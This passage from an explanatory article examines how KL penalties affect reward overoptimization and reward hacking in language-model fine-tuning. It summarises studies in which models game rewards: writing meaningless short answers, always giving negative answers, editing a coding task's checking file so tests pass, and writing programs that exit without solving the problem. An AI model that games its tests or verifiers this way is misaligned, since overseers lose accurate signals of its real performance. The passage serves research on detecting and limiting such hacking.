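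The reference model can also change during training. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for GRPO in the open-source library TRL, describes an optional setting that updates the reference every 512 steps to a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. Other systems periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

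Resets let the policy keep learning after a fixed penalty would have stopped it, but they weaken the limit on total drift. Suppose training reaches the optimum and that policy becomes the new reference. The next optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β) a second time, which gives the same policy as a single run with β half as large. In the three-answer example at β = 1, one reset raises the hack from 11% of responses to 93%. A moving-average reference should have a similar effect more gradually. A penalty with a moving reference mostly limits recent change, so a low KL from that reference doesn't show that the policy is still close to the original model.

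### Which recipes keep the penalty?

The KL penalty varies across training on verifiable rewards. According to Hugging Face, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.001. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) used 0.04. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes REINFORCE++, a method that includes a per-token penalty in the reward.

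DAPO has no KL penalty, and *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long responses, follows it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, also sets β to zero, as does GSPO, another variant, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*. By default, TRL sets β to zero and makes only one update per batch, which means clipping has no effect. A user who keeps both defaults therefore trains without a KL penalty or effective clipping, and how far the policy moves depends mainly on the reward, the learning rate and the number of steps.

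Researchers omit the penalty partly to avoid keeping a reference model in memory and running it on every response. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) omitted it for a different reason in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They compared GRPO with evolution strategies and set β to zero so that neither method had an explicit penalty, but they still measured KL divergence.

DAPO removes the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so there is no need to restrict that movement. Qwen2.5-32B scored 50 points on a mathematics competition with the DAPO recipe, compared with 30 with ordinary GRPO. The paper breaks down that gain step by step but doesn't include removing the penalty as a step, so it is unclear how much the removal contributed.

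Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, tried a compromise that relaxes the penalty only where the policy most needs to change. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on eight-digit addition. Most mistakes came from a few "critical tokens", where the original model's certainty was low and a wrong choice made the final answer wrong. They multiplied the penalty at each token by the original model's certainty raised to a power. With a power of 10, for example, the penalty falls to 90% of its full value where the certainty is 0.99, and to 3% where it is 0.7.

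The model was clearly better at addition when trained with the modified penalty. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its starting level. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the model and the task were very simple. Their reward was also accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how the method behaves with a flawed reward. If a hack begins at a token where the original model is unsure, the modified penalty would make the hack easier to learn too.

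### Is a penalty less necessary with a verifier?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the main reason for a penalty disappears when a rule-based verifier replaces a learned reward model. A learned model's scores are reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. A rule that compares final answers works the same way on every response, so the policy can move away from the reference model without making the reward less accurate.

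This argument covers errors that appear as the policy moves away from familiar responses, but not errors in the rule itself. DAPO uses a rule-based reward to avoid reward hacking, but its developers found it hard to write rules that could parse answers in every format. They had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new problem asked for a + b + c. This makes answers easier to check, but the rule still doesn't check the reasoning. The brevity reward that produced meaningless symbols was also a simple rule, not a learned model.

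Dropping the penalty also removes the only part of a pass-or-fail objective that stops rare exploits from becoming common among the passing responses. Without it, a policy that passes every test by exploiting the verifier scores the same as one that solves every problem.

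## How does reward hacking grow as the model moves away from its starting point?

In the three-answer example, the true reward rises and then falls as the penalty weakens. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern with human judges. They trained a reward model on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used PPO to train policies against it with a range of KL penalties. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

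Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 were long and full of oddities, though they still gave the gist of the post. The length may reflect a bias in the reward. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, a later reward model from the same project scored the new version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about 76% of the time.

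### A reward model in place of people

Tracing this rise and fall in detail takes far more human judgments than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and defined its scores as the true reward. They labeled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as better, which gave them 100,000 comparisons, and held back 10% of these for testing.

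They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, separately with PPO and with best-of-n. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. Best-of-n samples n responses from the unchanged starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means stronger optimization.

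One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| n | Answer, in short | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
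| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scores a tornado far above the right answer. The gold model is imperfect too, since it scores a pothole slightly above a sponge. Results for single prompts are often this erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They set the starting model's average reward to zero and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score. Two formulas fitted the results:

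Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and their values differ for each method and proxy. β describes how quickly the gains fade as the policy moves away from its starting point, and is not the weight of the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

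The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold reward there is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the gold reward is 1.25. By d = 5, or 25 nats, the whole gain has disappeared.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), so its position is very sensitive to β. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the KL divergence at the peak from about 20 nats to 106. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and one value of α fitted all proxy sizes in the PPO runs.

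More preference data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times worked less well than training on 8,000 different ones. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the gold reward then rises half as much as the proxy reward, however far optimization goes, and never declines.

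### How far does best-of-n move from the starting model?

Best-of-n leaves the parameters alone, but the responses it returns have a different distribution from the starting model's, so we can still calculate a KL divergence. Give each response a rank u, the share of the starting model's responses that score lower. Assume that no two responses have the same score and that each one is very rare. For the starting model, u is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average log of this density:

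log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n when u is the highest of n ranks. This gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

This formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another method. For example, if a model has just two equally likely responses, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

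The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice. It gives much too high a value for a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found a clear gap between the formula and the actual divergence at around n = 20. Plots that use the formula can therefore make best-of-n look less efficient than it is, since it may have reached the same reward with a smaller divergence than the plot shows.

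### Why does reinforcement learning use more KL?

PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and more to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how each method searches. Best-of-n always samples from the starting model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the previous update's policy, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n would need an n of about 10¹⁰⁹ to reach the 250 nats of the overoptimized summary model.

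Some of PPO's movement away from the starting model may be unrelated to the reward. Suppose a model chooses at random between two equally good phrasings, and training happens to make it always use one of them. This adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence and changes neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. Ten independent changes like this in one response add 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 does. An objective without a KL penalty doesn't discourage any of them. Conversely, a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

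Two methods can also produce very different policies at the same divergence. In the three-answer example, the true reward under best-of-n is highest at n = 44. The table compares that policy with the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, first at the same KL divergence and then at the same proxy reward:

| | Good | Ordinary | Hack | Proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-44 | 94.8% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 1.16 | 2.25 |
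| Penalized optimum, same KL | 17.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 2.23 | 2.25 |
| Penalized optimum, same proxy reward | 20.7% | 60.2% | 19.1% | 1.16 | 0.91 |

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would behave the same if the proxy gave the hack a 1.1 instead of a 5. The penalized optimum also depends on the size of the scores. Best-of-n still fails as n grows, returning the hack 63% of the time at n = 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of decline when the proxy is wrong only about its highest-scoring responses. A softer version of best-of-n, which doesn't always take the top response, reduced the damage.

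The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, so its KL divergence would be no higher than that of best-of-n at the same proxy reward. PPO's higher KL divergence must therefore come from the training process.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of how far one method has optimized, but a poor one for comparing different methods. The same caution applies to plots of evolution strategies and reinforcement learning against KL. Proxy reward worked better as a common scale. At equal proxy reward, PPO and best-of-n had more similar gold rewards than at equal KL, although PPO was behind at first and later reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who rated summaries from the two methods about equally at the same average proxy reward, even though the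 PPO policy was further from the starting model. Matching the proxy reward still doesn't guarantee equal hacking, as the last row of the table shows.

### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several penalty weights, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward there was the same as in an unpenalized run at the same divergence. The effect was much like stopping the unpenalized run early.

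The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as the theory predicts. Gold reward did not measurably increase, so the gap between the two widened.

A penalty can still be useful if it works this way, because a penalized run can settle by itself, while early stopping requires someone to choose when to stop. But the penalty weight is just as hard to choose. In experiments that vary the weight, a model trained with a stronger penalty may hack less only because it has stayed closer to its starting point.

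This was one experiment, and the researchers warned that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. They mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's clipping already slows the policy's movement, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they couldn't explain. Almost all their results come from InstructGPT prompts, though they saw similar-looking curves in a question-answering task.

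Another limitation is that the gold model is itself a reward model with the same basic architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes. If a policy exploits a shared mistake, the experiment counts that as real improvement. The measured curves could therefore understate how much people would dislike the results.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the penalized optimum, which we can rearrange to give the reward that would make a particular policy optimal:

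r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + a constant.

β is again the penalty weight. DPO adjusts the policy so that this implied reward is higher for the preferred response in each pair than for the rejected one. Training doesn't query a reward model on new responses, but that doesn't necessarily protect it from overoptimization.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that models trained with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, also overoptimize. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a weak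 penalty often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula is right.

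Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference data providing little information about most responses. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains two labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. The training loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that almost always gives C, which no one has judged. Which of these policies training produces depends on the search, as it does when rewards are tied.

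The usual training statistics didn't reveal the decline either. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy at predicting which response people preferred was almost unrelated to its win rate. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

### More data and repeated training

A common remedy is to pause training periodically, collect new preferences on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning formula. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the final gold reward rises by βd log k, where β is again the fitted constant. They assumed that the constants stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. By this estimate, the second stage adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd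 and the fourth 0.29βd.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated training with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimization.

The 2022 experiments gave no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from two limits on what any policy can gain. If the true rewards of the starting model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), which explains why gains first grow with the square root of KL. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, where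 the limit is 3.4 standard deviations. With a perfect reward, this method would gain about 3.2, close to the limit.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and provide no information about the quality of any others, so the gain can't be much more than that of the best of those 2M, roughly σ√(2 log 2M). With both limits, the achievable gain grows with √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. Doubling the useful KL divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

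To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M explained 99.0%, √M explained 80.3%, and M explained 57.1%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish, but weaker evidence for the square root, since log M fit almost as well without it.

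The formula describes the best achievable reward, not the decline beyond it. Aouad and colleagues tested it only on best-of-n and on a reweighting of the starting model's responses that approximates the penalized optimum. They didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning, so their results don't test the 2022 curve for PPO or the finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping.

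## Do KL penalties reduce reward hacking in experiments?

Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts like early stopping came from a single setting. Other researchers have varied β or removed the penalty, then judged the model by something other than the training reward. Their results depend heavily on the reward used in training. The penalty kept some training runs from failing but limited progress in others, and in one case a penalty weak enough to let the model learn also let it hack the reward.

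### Longer responses from a biased reward model

Reward models often favor long responses, so growth in length is an easily measured sign of hacking. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human rankings of chatbot responses. It agreed with people on 86.8% of test pairs where they preferred the longer response, but on only 39.3% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one, which is worse than chance. A policy could therefore raise its reward by writing more.

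They then used PPO to train Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with β set to 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses to 300 open-ended prompts with those of the starting model. The win score was 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/300, so 50 meant no improvement. A larger β kept responses from growing too long, but it also kept the policy closer to the starting model and lowered the win score.

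GPT-4's verdicts tend to favor long responses too, so some of that drop may come from length alone. Chen and colleagues therefore compared policies at equal average length, and found no simple rule for choosing β and the other training settings. When they clipped the reward model's scores to a fixed range, β made little difference for responses near the starting length of 220 tokens.

The formula for the penalized optimum suggests why clipping matters. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the hack makes up 93% of responses. If clipping lowers the hack's score from 5 to 2, its share falls to 3% and the share of good answers rises from 3% to 44%. Clipping helps most when hacks score well above good responses. Chen and colleagues found that clipping too tightly hindered useful learning.

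Correcting the reward worked better than tuning β. The modified reward model produces two scores that together predict human preferences. Training pushes one score to correlate with length and the other not to, and the policy then trains only on the second. This reduced the length bias but did not remove it, and the model still matched people's preferences on only 45.4% of pairs where they preferred the shorter response. Even so, at average lengths of 210 tokens or more, its policies had higher win scores than policies of equal length trained on the ordinary reward model. Those other policies also had clipping, an explicit length penalty and more tuning.

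Chen and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Singhal and colleagues (2023), who tried several changes to PPO, including a stronger KL penalty. The changes lowered the reward, and responses still grew longer than the starting model's.

### Too weak and too strong

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, tracked response quality throughout training for four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on learned rewards. GPT-4 compared their responses with those of the starting models. Without a KL penalty, PPO's win rate fell late in training. A KL penalty prevented the decline, but the improvement over the starting model was limited.

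They also varied β from 0.0001 to 0.5 with Llama 3 8B. They reported the results indirectly, by comparing each policy head-to-head with one trained using their own method, EPPO. EPPO replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on changes in how the model's last layer behaves. It sums the absolute values of the activations entering that layer, subtracts the same sum for the activations leaving it, and penalizes any change in this difference from the starting model.

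The table gives EPPO's lead over each opponent, in percentage points of wins minus losses. A smaller lead means a better opponent.

| Opponent of EPPO | Lead in dialogue | Lead in summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48 | 72 |
| PPO, no penalty | 56 | 53 |
| PPO, β = 0.0001 | 49 | 51 |
| PPO, β = 0.001 | 39 | 48 |
| PPO, β = 0.01 | 31 | 45 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 40 | 39 |
| PPO, β = 0.5 | 43 | 49 |

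In dialogue, PPO without a penalty did worse against EPPO than the untrained starting model did. With a moderate penalty, it did better than the starting model, but a stronger penalty removed much of that gain. The best β was 0.01 for dialogue and 0.1 for summaries, so a value that suits one task can be ten times too weak for another. In both columns, the best result came at an intermediate β, as the three-answer example predicts, though contests against a single opponent are only a rough measure of quality.

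### A reward model that needs no penalty

A KL penalty treats distance from the reference model as a warning that the reward may be wrong. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead put the caution into the reward model itself. They begin with an ordinary reward model and repeat three steps:

1. Sample 64 responses to a prompt from the starting policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
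2. Adjust the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a response from the reference model.
3. In the same adjustment, keep the reward model accurate on the human preference data.

The reward model r minimizes

(average r of the best-of-64 responses − average r of the reference responses) + λ · (error on human preferences),

where λ sets how much the preference data counts. If a response scores highly only because the preference data says nothing about responses like it, the reward model can lower its score at little cost. Lowering the score of a response that resembles ones people preferred would make the preference predictions worse.

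Xu and colleagues tested both reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1-billion-parameter Pythia models and PPO. Another language model judged whether each policy's summaries were better than human-written ones. The starting policy's summaries won 25.6% of the time.

| | Win rate with KL penalty | KL (nats) | Win rate without penalty | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
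| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward model and improved the one trained on the pessimistic model. The improved policy had a KL divergence of 114 nats from the reference model, so a large divergence is not by itself evidence of hacking, and a penalty that excludes every distant policy will also exclude good ones.

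The practical gain on summaries was small, since the pessimistic model without a penalty barely beat the ordinary model with one. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic model won by more, 98.3 to 91.8. The model that scored those reviews had also produced the preference labels, so its score was the true reward.

The pessimistic model held up at 114 nats, which is somewhat surprising because its training exposed it only to responses selected as the best of 64. Selecting responses this way gives a policy at most about 3.2 nats from the model that produced them. PPO went much further and could have found exploits that the reward model had never learned to score low. It evidently didn't find damaging ones here, but a larger policy or a longer run might.

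### Two β values with a mathematics verifier

Fewer experiments compare KL penalties when the reward comes from a verifier, partly because such training often uses little or no KL penalty, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes. Li and colleagues made one such comparison, using GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. The reward averaged correctness with a bonus, which went to responses under 200 tokens in one setting and to negative final answers in the other. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers, so the second bonus imitates a flaw in a grader.

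Most of their runs had no KL penalty, but they repeated both settings with β = 0.01 and β = 1. These are the results for the smaller model on problems held back from training:

| | Brevity bonus: short responses | Brevity bonus: accuracy | Negative bonus: negative answers | Negative bonus: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.4% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| No penalty | 100% | 11.9% | 99.9% | 2.1% |
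| β = 0.01 | 100% | 13.5% | 98.5% | 1.7% |
| β = 1 | 2.5% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| Correctness reward only | 11.4% | 31.0% | 3.6% | 31.0% |
| Bonus only for correct answers | 55.0% | 28.2% | 3.3% | 31.4% |

The weaker KL penalty didn't prevent either hack. The stronger one prevented both, but it also prevented almost all learning. The results were the same for the larger model. A value between 0.01 and 1 might have worked better, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

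The failure at β = 0.01 is worse than the theory of the KL penalty suggests. In the negative-answer setting, every correct answer earns at least 0.5 and no wrong answer earns more than 0.5. So for any β, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward, of all possible policies, answers correctly at least as often as the starting model. Training cut accuracy from 6.8% to 1.7%, so it must have ended far from that optimum.

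Li and colleagues' analysis of GRPO suggests a reason. A model can attempt the problem, which earns the correctness reward only when the attempt succeeds, or write a negative number, which earns the bonus every time. If attempts often fail, this trick has the higher average reward, and GRPO reinforces it. Li and colleagues proved that in a simplified version of this choice without a KL penalty, the average GRPO update eventually drives the policy to the trick from any starting point.

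The trick also works on every problem, while each correct answer takes different reasoning. *Wrong the Same Way* studied this effect in training on verifiers. Hacking increased more when an exploit worked on more prompts, and giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. The formula for the penalized optimum treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out any influence between prompts through shared parameters.

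Changing the reward solved most of the problem without a KL penalty. In the last row of the table, a response earns the bonus only if it is also correct, and accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone. Only lowering the bonus's weight was unreliable. In the negative-answer setting, the smaller model ended with nearly 100% negative answers at every weight tested, and lower weights only delayed this.

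KL divergence was more useful in these experiments as a measurement than as a penalty. Li and colleagues trained separate models on each reward alone for 300 steps. On mathematics, the per-token KL divergence from the starting model was 2.8 to 23 times as large for models trained on a bonus as for those trained on correctness. A developer could use this test to spot a reward that is easy to exploit. The test relies on the exploit being rare in the starting model. Li and colleagues also caution that a low divergence doesn't guarantee a good reward.

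### Coding tests that can be gamed

There is less direct evidence on coding. Li and colleagues also rewarded programs for speed, and some models learned to write programs that exit immediately without solving the problem. None of those runs used a KL penalty, so the results don't show whether one would have helped.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) introduced a task well suited to such a test. A model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by writing code, but it can also change the file that checks its solution. The proxy reward is whether the tests pass, and the true reward is whether the arithmetic is correct, so researchers can measure hacking exactly. A tiny amount of hacking examples in the supervised training data was enough to teach the model to hack, and later reinforcement learning amplified the behaviour.

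The reference model for a KL penalty is usually the model that comes out of supervised training, so the penalty's effect on hacking depends on how often that model hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty guarantees a low rate of hacking only if the reference model rarely hacks and the KL divergence stays small. If the reference model hacks on 0.1% of responses, a policy within 0.1 nats of it can hack on at most about 4%. If the reference model hacks on 5%, a policy within the same limit can hack on up to 17%.

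*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same coding task to compare sources of reward, and 10% of its supervised examples showed hacking. Models trained without using the test results hacked little but did not become much more accurate. The paper's own method, VARL, combines the verifier's reward with a learned reward for resembling human demonstrations. This discouraged hacking somewhat, provided the demonstrations showed the desired behaviour.

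### Behaviour outside the reward

A reward measures only some of the qualities developers care about, and training can change the others. In a writing experiment, *Right in the Right Way* found that a stronger KL penalty kept the model's text closer to human writing but limited the gain in reward. Removing the penalty raised the reward and moved the text further from human writing. VARL reached about the same win rate as the versions with a KL penalty while staying closer to human text and keeping more variety, so the penalty wasn't the best way to preserve these qualities at that win rate.

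Hacking can also spread to tasks outside training. Models that learned to hack in *Countdown-Code* also hacked on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Emergent misalignment is a broader version of this problem, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated prompts. Kaczér and colleagues (2025) studied a KL penalty as one of several defences developers could apply during such training.

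The usual KL penalty averages the divergence over the training prompts. It restrains behaviour on the trained task directly, and restrains other behaviour only because the same parameters produce it. A developer could instead measure the divergence on unrelated prompts, which should discourage changes elsewhere while leaving the model freer to learn the task. This would take extra computation and would do little to prevent a hack within the task.

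### Did the penalty prevent hacking or only slow learning?

Researchers can test whether a KL penalty prevented hacking or only slowed learning by recording proxy and true reward throughout training, then comparing penalized and unpenalized runs at equal proxy reward. If the penalized run has the same true reward at each level of proxy reward but takes more steps to reach that level, the penalty only delayed the hack. If its true reward is higher, the penalty changed how the policy earns proxy reward. If its proxy reward has hardly risen, the run shows only that the penalty slowed learning.

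It also helps to compare the highest true reward each run reaches, because comparing runs at equal proxy reward can favor the penalized one. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalized policy was closer to the starting model in such a comparison. Once gold reward had peaked, this difference alone would give the penalized policy a higher gold reward, even though an unpenalized run stopped at the right moment would have done just as well.

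Li and colleagues' results allow a rough version of the comparison. With the brevity bonus, the smaller model's average proxy reward was 0.56 without a penalty and 0.57 at β = 0.01. Its accuracy was 11.9% without the penalty and 13.5% with it, a difference smaller than the measurement noise of about two percentage points, so the weak penalty gave no measurable protection. At β = 1 the model avoided the hack because it learned almost nothing, with a proxy reward of 0.049 compared with 0.046 before training.

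Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show a real change in the relationship between the two rewards, although they varied the verifier instead of β. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with a verifier model checking each response against a list of criteria. Three stronger models then applied the same criteria.

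With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward kept rising after the reward from three stronger models had levelled off. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged newly met, the share that all three stronger models judged unmet rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate verifier, the two rewards rose together and that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They sampled responses from the policy with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those responses became when they removed the criteria. This drop estimates the KL divergence between the policy with the criteria and the policy without them. In all four main runs, the drop was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger models' reward peaked. If a KL penalty works mainly by stopping training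 early, a signal like this could have the same effect without requiring a choice of β.

The penalty worked most clearly at moderate β values in Miao and colleagues' dialogue task and in the penalized run on Xu and colleagues' ordinary reward model. In both cases, the penalized policy ended better than the starting model and the unpenalized one ended worse, so the penalty did more than suppress learning. We can't tell from final win rates whether it also did more than early stopping would have. Xu and colleagues' unpenalized policy finished with a 7.2% win rate, but it may have been as good as the penalized one earlier in training.

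## How can a model hack its reward while staying close to the reference model?

KL divergence measures changes in probability, so a hack that requires only a small change adds little divergence. The hack may earn so much reward that occasional use is enough, or the reference model may already hack often. A few unusual tokens may also be enough to start a long run of bad behaviour.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

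Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million attempts, and training raises that to once in a hundred. The KL divergence is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 ≈ 0.08 nats.

The response is now 10,000 times as likely, but 99% of the policy's output is the same as before. If the proxy scores the response at 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by about 10. At β = 1, the KL penalty subtracts only 0.08.

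Whether a model can earn a high proxy reward while staying close to the reference model depends on the tail of the proxy's scores, meaning the chance that a response from the reference model scores above some high value t. The tail is light if this chance shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, as it does for a normal distribution. It is heavy if the chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(at) · P(score > t) grows without limit for every a above zero.

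Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward target and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit. One way to build such a policy is to raise the total probability of all responses scoring above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses contribute at least c to the average reward, and the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(score > t)), where P is the probability under the reference model. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

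This table shows the construction with c = 1 for three invented score distributions. Each change raises the average proxy reward by about 1 or more.

| Scores above | New probability | KL if P(score > t) = 1/t³ (heavy) | KL if P(score > t) = e^(−t) (light) | KL for a standard normal (light) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 | 5,000 |

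As the KL divergence approaches zero, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average must then approach its average under the reference model, however high the proxy reward is. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. No value of β prevents it, because the total Z in the formula for the penalized optimum is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

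Light-tailed errors in the proxy reward can be harmless. Kwa and colleagues considered a proxy equal to the true reward plus an independent error, where both terms are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit. They proved that weakening the KL penalty then raises the average true reward without limit. The factor exp(reward/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error, so the optimal policy favors good responses as strongly as it would with a perfect proxy.

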